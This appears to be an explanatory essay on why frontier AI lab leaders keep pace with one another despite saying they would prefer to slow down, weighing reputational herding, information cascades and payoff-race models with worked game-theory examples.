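# Reputational herding among AI lab leaders and the difficulty of slowing down alone

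## What is the puzzle, and what are the possible explanations?

In reputational herding, a decision-maker goes against their own private view to follow their peers, because the people who judge the decision will forgive a shared mistake more readily than a lone one. Economists developed the idea to explain the behavior of fund managers, bankers and forecasters. It may also help explain the behavior of *frontier labs*, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Several of their leaders say that development should go more slowly, yet their companies have moved at roughly the same pace as one another.

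At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, for example, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in work on bigger models, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter, also gives the rest of his answer, that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees".

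Hassabis shared another Davos stage with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, and Amodei said he would prefer that too. "Well, you could just slow down," said the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. In the same conversation, Hassabis said his company was getting used to shipping its models "more and more quickly". In February he told Fortune, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will" (*How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*, 2026).

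Chang had asked about a *coordinated pause*, an agreed halt to specified AI development by several companies or states at the same time. Minton Beddoes was suggesting a *unilateral slowdown*, in which one company delays or halts and its rivals do not. A milder option, *pacing*, limits how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without a full halt. More than 1,200 lab employees had pacing in mind when they asked the US government for help in the summer of 2026.

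Wright thought Hassabis's answer was a pretty easy thing to say, since nobody expects all the other players to agree any time soon. That objection is fair, because a conditional yes requires nothing of a leader while the condition is remote. The Davos remarks therefore cannot show how strong the leaders' doubts are, but they do show that two leaders were willing to say they would prefer slower development while their companies carried on.

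### Who sets a lab's pace, and who judges those people?

A chief executive speaks for a lab but shares control over how fast it moves. The chief scientist has a large say in what the lab trains next, and Fortune (2026) reported that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, signed the summer statement, as did Amodei. A board can also remove executives. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, then took him back within days after staff and investors objected.

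Funding also limits a lab's ability to slow down. In January 2026 Altman was reportedly meeting Middle Eastern investors about a round of more than $50 billion, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Labs also raise money from cloud companies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how a cloud company buys a stake in a lab, which then spends the capital on computing, mostly from that same company. An ordinary venture investor would press the lab to spend less on infrastructure, but the cloud company earns revenue when the lab spends more. Google DeepMind has no outside backer of that sort, but Sundar Pichai, chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in 2024 that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than that of over-investing, as quoted in The Economist's *What are the threats to the $1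 trillion artificial intelligence boom*.

Many of the people who influence a lab's pace also judge its leader, as do officials, the press and employees who could leave for a rival. None of them can see the leader's *private signal*, which is what one decision-maker knows or believes that others cannot observe. Here, it is the leader's own estimate of the risk. They see what the leader chose, what rivals chose and, later, how things turned out. Herding models start from this kind of setting, though it is an inference that AI labs fit it.

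### Four explanations for a common pace

*Herding* means copying others' choices despite having private information that favors a different choice. Labs that move at similar speeds because they all buy the same chips are not herding.

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the classic statement of the reputational version in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936). He argued that long-term investors who work under "committees or boards or banks" look rash to average opinion. If they succeed, people only become more convinced that they are rash, and if they fail in the short run, they get little mercy. He concluded that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally."

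*Reputational herding* is herding that occurs because observers judge ability partly by whether a decision matched those of peers. It depends on *sharing the blame*, which means that an error damages a reputation less when peers made it too. *A Peer-based Model of Fat-tailed Outcomes* (2013) records a complaint among fund managers that a manager who breaks even gets little credit if the herd loses money and gets fired if the herd makes money. In AI, the second case corresponds to a lab leader who slows down, watches rivals release better models without any disaster, and has to explain this to the board. A *common shock*, meaning a bad event visible to all, could change that leader's position by making any one party's caution look less like a personal failing.

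An *information cascade* produces the same behaviour with no concern for reputation. People see what others have done, assume those choices reflect better information than their own, and copy them. In its survey of this literature, *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) explains that private information then stops becoming public, and a confident but fragile consensus forms. A lab leader in a cascade would reason that rivals with excellent safety researchers are still going ahead, so the danger may be smaller than it looked. The rivals may be reasoning the same way about that leader. Copying is more tempting when information is poor, and estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are very imprecise. *Critical Market Crashes* cites a study that found less herding among investment newsletters when their private information was more precise.

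In a *payoff race*, each company goes fast because it would lose money, power or security by falling behind, whatever observers think of its leader. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that each gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the danger that their speed adds. With illustrative numbers, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The labs race even though no one in the model has a reputation to protect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support from human behaviour. Participants in a laboratory game often chose the unsafe option even at the highest level of private risk, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. Volunteers in a game are very different from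 chief executives, but the results still show that competition can push people toward unsafe choices.

Leaders may also sincerely believe that continuing is right. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected reasons people give for this, including that safety work is most useful just before dangerous systems arrive and that advanced AI will reduce other threats to humanity. The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve* discusses an argument more specific to Anthropic, that aligning powerful AI may require powerful AI, so a careful lab should build a lead and use it, perhaps three to six months of it, for safety work at the critical moment. Someone can hold that view and still be very worried. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), whoever is willing to build the most powerful systems fastest probably also underestimates the risks the most. Competition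 could therefore favor leaders who sincerely think the risks are lower than they are.

The explanations differ most in their assumptions about private doubt. The entries below apply each one to lab leaders. For the two herding explanations, this requires extending models from other fields.

| Explanation | Why the leader keeps pace | Private doubt about continuing | What would slow the leader down |
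|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational herding | A lone error costs more reputation than a shared one | Present, and it survives the decision | Company: rivals slow too, or a common shock gives cover |
| Information cascade | Rivals' choices look like better evidence than one's own estimate | Present at first, then outweighed | Learning what rivals privately think |
| Payoff race | Falling behind costs money, power or security | Not needed, and too weak to matter if present | A change in the stakes, for example through enforced rules |
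| Sincere belief | Continuing looks right on the merits | Absent, even if worry about AI is great | New evidence about the risk |

These explanations can overlap. For example, Anthropic's argument for having a lead is a sincere belief about what to do in a payoff race, and it would be much weaker if the other labs stopped racing.

### Two games that look alike from outside

Commentators usually describe the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Shakeel Hashim did so in Transformer after Davos, and Axios used the phrase in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Whether the description fits depends on the payoffs, and Grace gives simple rules for calculating them. Each of two players either builds or holds back. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. In each cell below, Lab A's payoff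 comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B holds back | Lab B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, +9 |
| **Lab A builds** | +9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Lab A does better by building whether or not Lab B builds. If Lab B doesn't build, Lab A gets +9 instead of 0, and if Lab B does, Lab A gets −1 instead of −10. Lab B faces the same choice, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

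Now add a 50 per cent chance that any building at all destroys everything, at a cost of 10 to each player. The expected payoffs become these:

| Assurance game | Lab B holds back | Lab B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Lab A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If Lab B builds, Lab A still prefers to build, since −6 is better than −10. But if Lab B holds back, Lab A now prefers to hold back too. This is an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the others do and to race if they race. It is also called the stag hunt or the trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the name "trust dilemma" in arguing that a race between states to build superintelligence has this form. The game has two equilibria, one where both labs hold back and one where both build. In each, neither lab would want to change its choice on its own.

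A *conditional commitment*, which is a promise to act in a stated way if, and only if, named others do the same or a named event occurs, has different effects in the two games. Suppose Lab A says "I will hold back if you will." In the assurance game, Lab B can expect 0 from holding back and −6 from building, so it holds back. Lab A then has no reason to cheat, because cheating would turn its 0 into −1. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lab B has little reason to trust the same promise, because it knows that once it has held back, Lab A can collect 9 by building. The promise needs enforcement, such as a penalty of more than 9 for building after agreeing not to. A penalty of 10 would reduce the reward for cheating to −1, the same as in the second table.

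Even in the assurance game, a lab that holds back loses out if its rival does not. On these numbers, Lab A should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that Lab B will too. So a promise has to be believable, and being able to check on a rival matters even when nobody wants to cheat.

The size of the danger determines which game the labs are in. Under Grace's rules, a chance of destruction below 45 per cent gives the prisoner's dilemma, 45 to 90 per cent gives the assurance game, and above 90 per cent neither side would build even if the other did. Grace invented the payoffs, so the percentages don't apply to real labs. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern in a much richer model, where two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium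 and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels both racing and pacing can be equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is.

Hassabis's "I think so" fits either table, because in both of them mutual restraint beats a mutual race. To tell which one applies, we would need to know what he would do after everyone else had stopped. Amodei came closer to answering that question. He said at Davos that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", which he was very confident they could work out. He seems to regard the contest with Hassabis as an assurance game and the contest with China as something that needs enforcement. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that every adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt. An enforced agreement would therefore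 work whichever game is being played, while a promise alone would work only in the stag hunt.

### Herding research and AI labs

Neither table accounts for how investors and the board judge a leader. Reputational herding adds this, and a small change to the second table illustrates its effect. Suppose a leader who holds back while the rival builds loses a further 5 units of standing with investors and the board. The leader must then be 90 per cent confident that the rival will hold back, up from 80 per cent, before doing the same. Restraint by both labs is still an equilibrium, but it is harder to reach. This extension is an inference, and the 5 units are invented, like the other payoffs.

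The formal models of reputational herding come from finance. *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (2015) traces the idea from Keynes to a 1990 paper by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which agents under certain conditions mimic others and ignore their own substantive information. No published study appears to apply that model to the leaders of AI labs. The nearest work concerns financial firms deciding whether to use AI. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), an investment institution's payoff from adopting AI includes a "career concern" term, taken from Scharfstein and Stein, that grows as more institutions adopt. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models what happens after adoption and predicts that investment managers' portfolios will converge. In its data, large US managers' portfolios were about a third more alike during the 2020 pandemic than in calmer quarters since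 late 2016. This is weak evidence of herding, since all managers received the same news about the pandemic.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies a social explanation directly to the labs. It compares them with earlier organisations that gradually came to treat warning signs as acceptable, and lists the "economic and reputational stakes attached to being first" among the pressures. Wanting to be first is a different motive from fearing to be wrong alone. If a rival pauses, a leader who fears blame can pause with less risk of being singled out, but a leader who wants to be first has a chance to get ahead.

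The financial models also apply only partly to AI labs. A fund manager who loses money along with everyone else still has to answer to clients afterwards. If an AI system caused the worst outcomes that lab leaders talk about, there might be nobody left to assign blame. Sharing the blame can matter only for errors that the people assigning it survive, such as a wasted investment, a lost lead, or a serious but limited accident. These are also the errors that might lead a board to dismiss a chief executive.

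## How can concern for reputation make leaders copy one another?

Keynes observed that a conventional failure harms a reputation less than an unconventional one. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains why sensible observers would judge this way. Skilled people tend to look at the same facts, so when those facts are misleading, they make the same mistake, while unskilled people make unrelated ones. An observer who cannot see skill directly will therefore hold a lone mistake against a manager more than a shared one.

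### The model step by step

Suppose two investment managers, Ruth and Paul, face the same opportunity, which will turn out either good or bad. Each manager is either able or not, and nobody, including Ruth and Paul, knows which. Each receives a private signal about the investment, which is informative if the manager is able and noise otherwise. The key assumption is that able managers see "a piece of the same truth", as *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) puts it. If Ruth and Paul are both able, they get the same signal, whether it is right or wrong.

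Ruth decides first. Paul sees her decision but not her signal, and makes his own. Afterwards everyone learns whether the investment was good, even if neither manager made it, and observers revise their opinion of both. Ruth and Paul care only about that final opinion. They get no share of the profits and don't mind losses. This assumption is extreme, but it isolates the effect of reputation.

In a numerical example, half of all managers are able, good and bad investments are equally likely, and an able manager's signal is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose 400 pairs like Ruth and Paul are all looking at an investment that is in fact good. On average, both managers are able in 100 pairs, only Ruth is able in 100, only Paul is able in 100, and neither is able in 100. Observers assume that each manager acts on their own signal.

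Ruth invests while Paul wrongly declines in 75 pairs. Only Ruth is able in 40 of these, only Paul in 10, and neither in 25. They are never both able, because then they would agree. Observers therefore put the chance that Paul is able at 10 in 75, or 13 per cent. Both wrongly decline in 65 pairs, and Paul is able in 30 of those, or 46 per cent. He makes the same mistake in both cases, but it harms his reputation much less when Ruth makes it too.

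The same counting gives the rest of the middle column below. In the right-hand column, able managers do not share a signal, and each is right or wrong independently of the others.

| Observers' estimate of the chance that Paul is able | Able managers share a signal | Able managers' signals are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Paul is right and so is Ruth | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Paul is right and Ruth is wrong | 0.53 | 0.62 |
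| Paul is wrong and so is Ruth | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Paul is wrong and Ruth is right | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| **Expected rating if Paul copies Ruth against his own signal** | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| **Expected rating if Paul follows his own signal** | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Suppose Ruth has invested and Paul's signal is bad. The two signals cancel out, so Paul thinks the investment is equally likely to be good or bad. If able managers share a signal, he can expect a rating of 0.56 from copying Ruth and 0.33 from dissenting, so he copies. He doesn't have to believe that Ruth knows better. Even being right alone is worse for him than being right with Ruth, because two able managers never disagree in this model, so any disagreement lowers both their ratings before the outcome is known. If the signals are independent, observers learn nothing about Paul from whether Ruth agreed with him. Copying and dissenting then both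 give an expected rating of 0.45, so Paul has no reputational reason to copy.

If Paul always copies, observers will work that out and learn nothing from his choices, so his rating will stay at 0.5 whatever happens. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, say that conformity "preserves the fog" around a manager's ability. Copying is still the better choice as long as observers assume that a manager who deviates must have seen a contrary signal, since that assumption would leave Paul at 0.33. In a longer line of managers, the others all copy the first and never reveal what they know.

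### Copying a peer or pleasing the audience?

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able managers to make correlated errors. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that it usually doesn't. The tie at 0.45 exists only because good and bad investments were exactly equally likely at the start. Suppose instead that everyone initially gives the investment a 60 per cent chance of being good, and that signals are independent. If Ruth gets a good signal and invests, and Paul then gets a bad signal, the two signals cancel and he is back at 60 per cent. He can expect a rating of 0.48 from investing and 0.42 from declining, so he copies Ruth even though able managers' errors are uncorrelated.

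But if Ruth had declined and Paul's signal were good, the odds would again be 60 per cent and the ratings again 0.48 and 0.42, so Paul would invest and contradict her. Concern for his reputation pulls him toward whatever observers already thought likely, and he follows Ruth only when her choice matches that. Moreno de Barreda asks of this result, "Is it really herding?", and the doubt seems reasonable. Brandenburger and Polak (1996) get a similar distortion with no copying. In their model, managers who care about the current share price make the choices that the market favors, even when their own information is better.

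The 60 per cent example also shows how concern for reputation can lead to bad decisions when the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. Suppose the investment earns 1 if it is good and loses 2 if it is bad. With a 60 per cent chance of being good, it loses 0.2 on average, so Paul's investors would want him to decline. He invests anyway, because his rating depends on whether he was right and not on how much he lost. Similarly, an AI lab leader who mainly feared looking wrong would give too little weight to an unlikely catastrophe, because continuing would usually look right in hindsight.

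Managers have less reason to herd when they know something about their own ability. Drawing on earlier work by Brett Trueman and by Christopher Avery and Judith Chevalier, Ottaviani and Sørensen gave managers some private information about how able they are. A manager who is confident enough prefers to dissent. With the original numbers and even odds, Paul breaks with Ruth once he privately puts his chance of being able above 67 per cent if able managers share signals, or above about 55 per cent if they don't. Between those two figures, he herds only because he can share the blame. Some managers with little reason for confidence also contradict their predecessor to seem confident, which economists call *anti-herding*.

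### When standing apart pays

*Herding and anti-herding* (Effinger and Polborn, 2001) assumes instead that an expert is most valuable as the only able one. If that premium is large enough, the expert who goes second always opposes the first. Otherwise, herding may result. In Ruth and Paul's case, if able managers share signals and Paul's signal contradicts Ruth's, dissent gives him a 33 per cent chance of looking like the only able manager, against 19 per cent if he copies her. He should dissent if being the only able manager is worth an extra 1.5 times the value of simply being able. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* finds that decision-makers with career concerns contradict public information too often, and that some refuse free advice so that they can be seen to act alone.

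Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, considered managers who could adopt an innovation that is better than the industry standard. Most of them may refuse. Observers judge a manager by comparison with peers, and the comparison is more accurate when everyone does the same thing, because shared luck cancels out. Average managers value that accuracy when they would lose a lot by falling below some minimum, such as the level at which a board fires people. The managers who deviate are the very good ones, who are far enough above the minimum not to need the accuracy, and the very bad ones, who would rather be judged less accurately.

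Other studies disagree about whether people with high reputations herd less. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (Yan, 2025) argues that they do, because a high reputation gives them confidence in their own signals and protects them if things go badly. Yan compared award-winning stock analysts with runners-up of similar ability, and the overall results fit the theory. Similarly, in *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009), well-regarded fund managers pay for their own information while poorly regarded ones herd. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), however, finds that the experts with the highest reputations play safe. People act on their advice more often, which makes their failures more visible, and under the paper's assumptions, the harm from a failure increasingly outweighs the benefit of a success as an expert's reputation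 grows.

In this model, an expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is above L/(G + L), where L is the reputation lost in a visible failure and G is the reputation gained in a success. If a failure loses three times as much reputation as a success gains, the expert needs to be 75 per cent sure of success. A bonus paid only for success is added to G, so a bonus worth twice the original G lowers the threshold to 50 per cent.

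I would not expect these results to settle whether famous AI executives herd more or less than obscure ones.

For Lukyanov and Vlasova, "playing safe" means choosing the option that leaves no outcome to judge, while for Yan it means doing what peers do. These conflict for a lab leader, because slowing down is the cautious choice for the world, but keeping pace with other labs may be the cautious choice for the leader's own career.

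*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) describes a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, the manager exaggerates new private information and makes bold moves. Later, the same manager becomes too reluctant to change course, because a change would suggest that the earlier decisions were mistaken. A lab leader who made a name by betting on ever larger models might be slow to reverse for this reason, even without peers to copy.

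### Copying because others may know better

Information cascades can look like reputational herding from outside. Abhijit Banerjee published one model of them in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another that year. In both models, people decide in sequence and want only to be right. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews both models and the research that followed.

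Suppose that in this setting everyone's signal is equally accurate. Ruth follows her signal and invests. If Paul's signal is bad, it cancels out Ruth's good one and he tosses a coin. The two theories differ here, because a Paul who cared about his reputation would strictly prefer to copy Ruth. Suppose Paul invests and a third manager, Nadia, has a bad signal. She knows that Ruth's signal was good and that Paul's probably was, so she invests despite her own. The next person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was, so everyone who follows invests too.

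Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that even with very poor signals, a cascade begins within the first four people more than 93 per cent of the time. If each signal is right 55 per cent of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice 43 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 45 per cent error rate of someone deciding alone. Since people in a cascade know that it rests on little evidence, a small piece of public news can end it.

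Prices can prevent cascades in a stock market, because each purchase raises the price and makes the next one less attractive to anyone without good news of their own. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model by Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky in which this keeps investors using their private signals, unless they are also unsure how well informed the other investors are. AI labs have no such price. Chips and researchers become more expensive when every lab wants them, but those higher prices do not reflect what each leader privately thinks about the danger. The lack of such a price may make cascades more plausible in new technology. In *Herding through booms and busts*, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) model investors who herd into an innovation of unknown quality and produce a boom and a bust.

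### How well do AI labs fit?

Scharfstein and Stein's model can be applied to the labs by treating "investing" as building at full speed and a "good" investment as one where doing so turns out fine. This application is entirely inference, and some parts of the model fit the labs better than others.

The herding model requires *able* leaders' errors to be more alike than other people's. AI labs do seem prone to correlated errors, since they train similar models, hire from one another and read the same safety research, so a flaw in the shared evidence would mislead several of them at once. But the same could be true of less able leaders. Suppose two managers who are not able also see the same signal as each other, perhaps because they both trust the same flawed benchmark. With only that change to Ruth and Paul's example, Paul gets 0.45 from copying and 0.50 from dissent. If everyone in the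 industry relies on the same tests, regardless of skill, a shared mistake is little evidence that anyone who made it is able.

The original model also applies equally to speeding up and slowing down. If Ruth had declined to invest, Paul would have declined too, so if a respected lab slowed first, the others should follow. Explaining why labs keep going fast requires either an early mover who went fast or an audience that already expects speed to succeed, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's version. The second seems likely for investors, given that Sundar Pichai was telling Alphabet's investors that under-investing was the bigger risk. If so, a change in the audience's expectations could lead the labs to slow down.

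But whoever moves first gets little protection. Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest that Paul's imitation also protects Ruth, but Ottaviani and Sørensen note that automatic imitation does not change the market's view of the person being imitated. Observers would rate Ruth on her own record, at 0.62 if she was right and 0.29 if she was wrong.

Job security varies a lot between labs. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman once, while Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and has much less to fear from directors. The minimum that average managers fear falling below in Zwiebel's model hardly applies to him. Founders this secure should find it easier to depart from their peers and follow their own judgment, but that judgment may favor speed. In July 2026, Zuckerberg departed from his peers in that direction. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow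 AI* reports that he said tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", in the same week that Meta's own chief scientist signed the statement on pacing.

A leader might instead build a good reputation on caution, as Anthropic has tried to do. In Effinger and Polborn's model, an expert is valued more for being the only able one, so a lab that stood out for its caution could gain staff, customers and the trust of officials. But the response to the July statement was discouraging, because critics questioned the leaders' motives. According to The Next Web, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop," and others suspected large labs of trying to keep out competitors. Observers in Scharfstein and Stein's model, by contrast, judge only ability. A lab that actually gave up revenue to slow down would be harder to accuse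 of bad faith, though it might still look foolish.

A leader's reputation also depends on whether observers can find out who was right. If one lab holds back while the others continue, the others' results show whether its fears were justified, and every month without a disaster counts against it. If all of them hold back, nobody learns what would have happened. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, a safe choice that produces no outcome leaves a reputation unchanged. A coordinated pause would protect leaders in much the same way, but a unilateral slowdown could not.

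The managers in these models also never speak to each other. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, asks why Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Amodei don't discuss a mutual pause, given that all four say AI poses a huge risk. A frank private conversation could end a cascade, because each leader would learn what the others think. It would do less to reduce reputational herding, because their boards and investors would not have heard it.

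Public doubts reach both audiences. Senior executives signed the July statement, and in September one of them, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, called racing at all costs "absurd". Yet Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) still described executives who felt they could not safely slow the race on their own. This is some evidence against a pure cascade, which should weaken once private doubts become public. It is not decisive, because the signatories asked for the means to slow down *if it ever becomes necessary*, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and someone can sign that while believing it is right to continue for now.

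A common shock could make it easier to stop projects, even for leaders who keep their doubts to themselves. In *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd*, Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev model managers who put off closing bad projects because closing one looks like an admission of failure. When a shock forces some of the industry to close projects, managers whose projects were unaffected close theirs too, since others may blame the shock. Managers get similar cover in Raghuram Rajan's model of bank lending. A serious AI accident at one lab might let leaders elsewhere stop work they already had doubts about, but until then, hoping for such cover would give them another reason to wait.

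The reputational model fits worst when a disaster leaves nobody to assign blame, a step beyond Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A leader who cared only about reputation would then have more reason to keep pace, since observers could punish a false alarm but would not be around to reward a correct one. If a bad outcome leaves nobody to rate Paul, he can no longer share the blame for it or get credit for having seen it coming. Only the good outcome counts, and there copying gives him 0.65 and dissent 0.13. The average advantage of copying rises from 0.22 to 0.26, and with independent signals it rises from zero to about 0.16. Real leaders presumably also want to survive, which the model leaves out, but that gives them a reason to slow down alone only if doing so would make the disaster less likely while their rivals carry on.

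## Could the race itself explain the common pace without any herding?

A lab leader with no reputation to protect could still have good reasons to keep up with rivals. What each lab stands to gain or lose in the race may be enough to keep them all at a similar speed, however worried their leaders are. Economists have studied such races for decades, and some of their recent work deals specifically with AI labs, which the herding literature does not.

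### Racing with nobody watching

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

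Suppose two teams each think a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and luck in capability can change a team's score by twice as much as dropping every precaution would. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. With five teams under the same conditions, the risk is 60 per cent. It falls to 20 per cent if the five teams mind losing half as much. The teams in this model have no audience, so the danger comes entirely from what they gain by winning.

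These teams differ only in their luck, so the model does little to explain why labs with different attitudes would move together. Polborn (2025) gives a reason in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In his model, each player decides how much freedom to allow a risky technology. More freedom makes the technology more useful in a later competition, but past some unknown point it causes a catastrophe that hits every player. The risk depends only on the choice of the player who allows the most freedom. A more careful player gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, and would do better to match the least careful one.

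In equilibrium, every player therefore chooses the same level of restraint, even if some care much more than others about avoiding a catastrophe. The preferences of the player who most wants to win determine which levels are possible. This is a serious rival to the herding explanation because it also explains why worried leaders would keep pace with less worried ones. In Polborn's model, a worried leader keeps pace because slowing down alone would achieve nothing, rather than out of fear of looking foolish.

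That conclusion depends on the assumption that only the least careful player affects the risk. If every lab's speed adds some danger, as in Gan's model, a careful lab reduces the risk a little by slowing down. Polborn's players also have a coordination problem. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, but safer equilibria may also exist. If players choose one after another instead of all at once, they can settle on the safest one.

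### When would two firms slow down?

Armstrong's teams and Polborn's players choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than racing.

There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits permanently. The *hazard*, meaning the rate at which disasters arrive, may rise as capability gets further ahead of safety. Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns

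profit = exp(αA − βB).

A firm's profit grows at rate α with each unit of its own capability and falls at rate β with each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

The hazard changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the real, changing hazard does. It equals 1/R − (r − α + β), where r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, and R is the value of joint racing, starting level with safety, divided by current yearly profit.

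For example, let α be 0.3, β be 0.1 and g be 0.5, with time measured in years. If both firms race, their profits grow at 20 per cent a year. If both move at the speed of safety, their profits grow at 10 per cent a year and they face no danger. Racing therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth, and it stops being worthwhile for the pair once the effective hazard reaches 0.10 a year. In general, this cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β). With a discount rate of 30 per cent, the values are as follows.

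| Effective hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing only |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Both |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 5.0 | Pacing only |

In the middle row, both firms would prefer to pace, but pacing and racing are both equilibria. If the two firms are level and only one slows down, nobody is any safer, because the other firm's capability then determines the danger.

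A firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up. Meanwhile, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, or 15 percentage points a year here. If its rival always races, the firm will therefore slow down only if the effective hazard is above 0.15. When the hazard is between 0.10 and 0.15, the firms are in an assurance game.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the outcome of slowing down depends on the rival's response. A firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then paces as well, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again and ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had never slowed.

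Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would fall from 0.10 and 0.15 to 0.04 and 0.06, because the firms would give up less growth by pacing. Impatience can raise them. When the hazard rises during a race, firms that discount the future heavily give less weight to the later period, when the hazard is highest, so they race in more cases.

Hassabis and Amodei's remarks at Davos fit the middle row well. Two profit-seeking firms could both sincerely prefer a slower pace and still race, even if neither leader cared what a board or an investor thought of them. But nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for real labs, so we can't tell from the model which row they are in. The model also assumes that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Leaders who also cared about the harm to others would find pacing easier to sustain than the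 table suggests.

### What rivals can see

Labs usually use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A firm that secretly breaks an agreement to pace can then build a lead before the rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

With the figures used above and a constant hazard of 0.12, pacing can be sustained only if the delay is shorter than about 2.4 years. At a hazard of 0.105, the limit is about six months. Joint racing, however, is an equilibrium whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR, a research group that tests AI models, follow their internal progress.

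In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assumed that stopping is permanent and ends any further risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, where a firm would want to stop even if it could get further ahead of a rival that stood still. So whichever firm stops first knows that the other will stop too. But if news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain.

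Trust matters in a similar way if each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops, whatever the danger. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Amodei's different attitudes at Davos to Hassabis and to China would make sense in this model even if the danger and the profits were the same in both contests.

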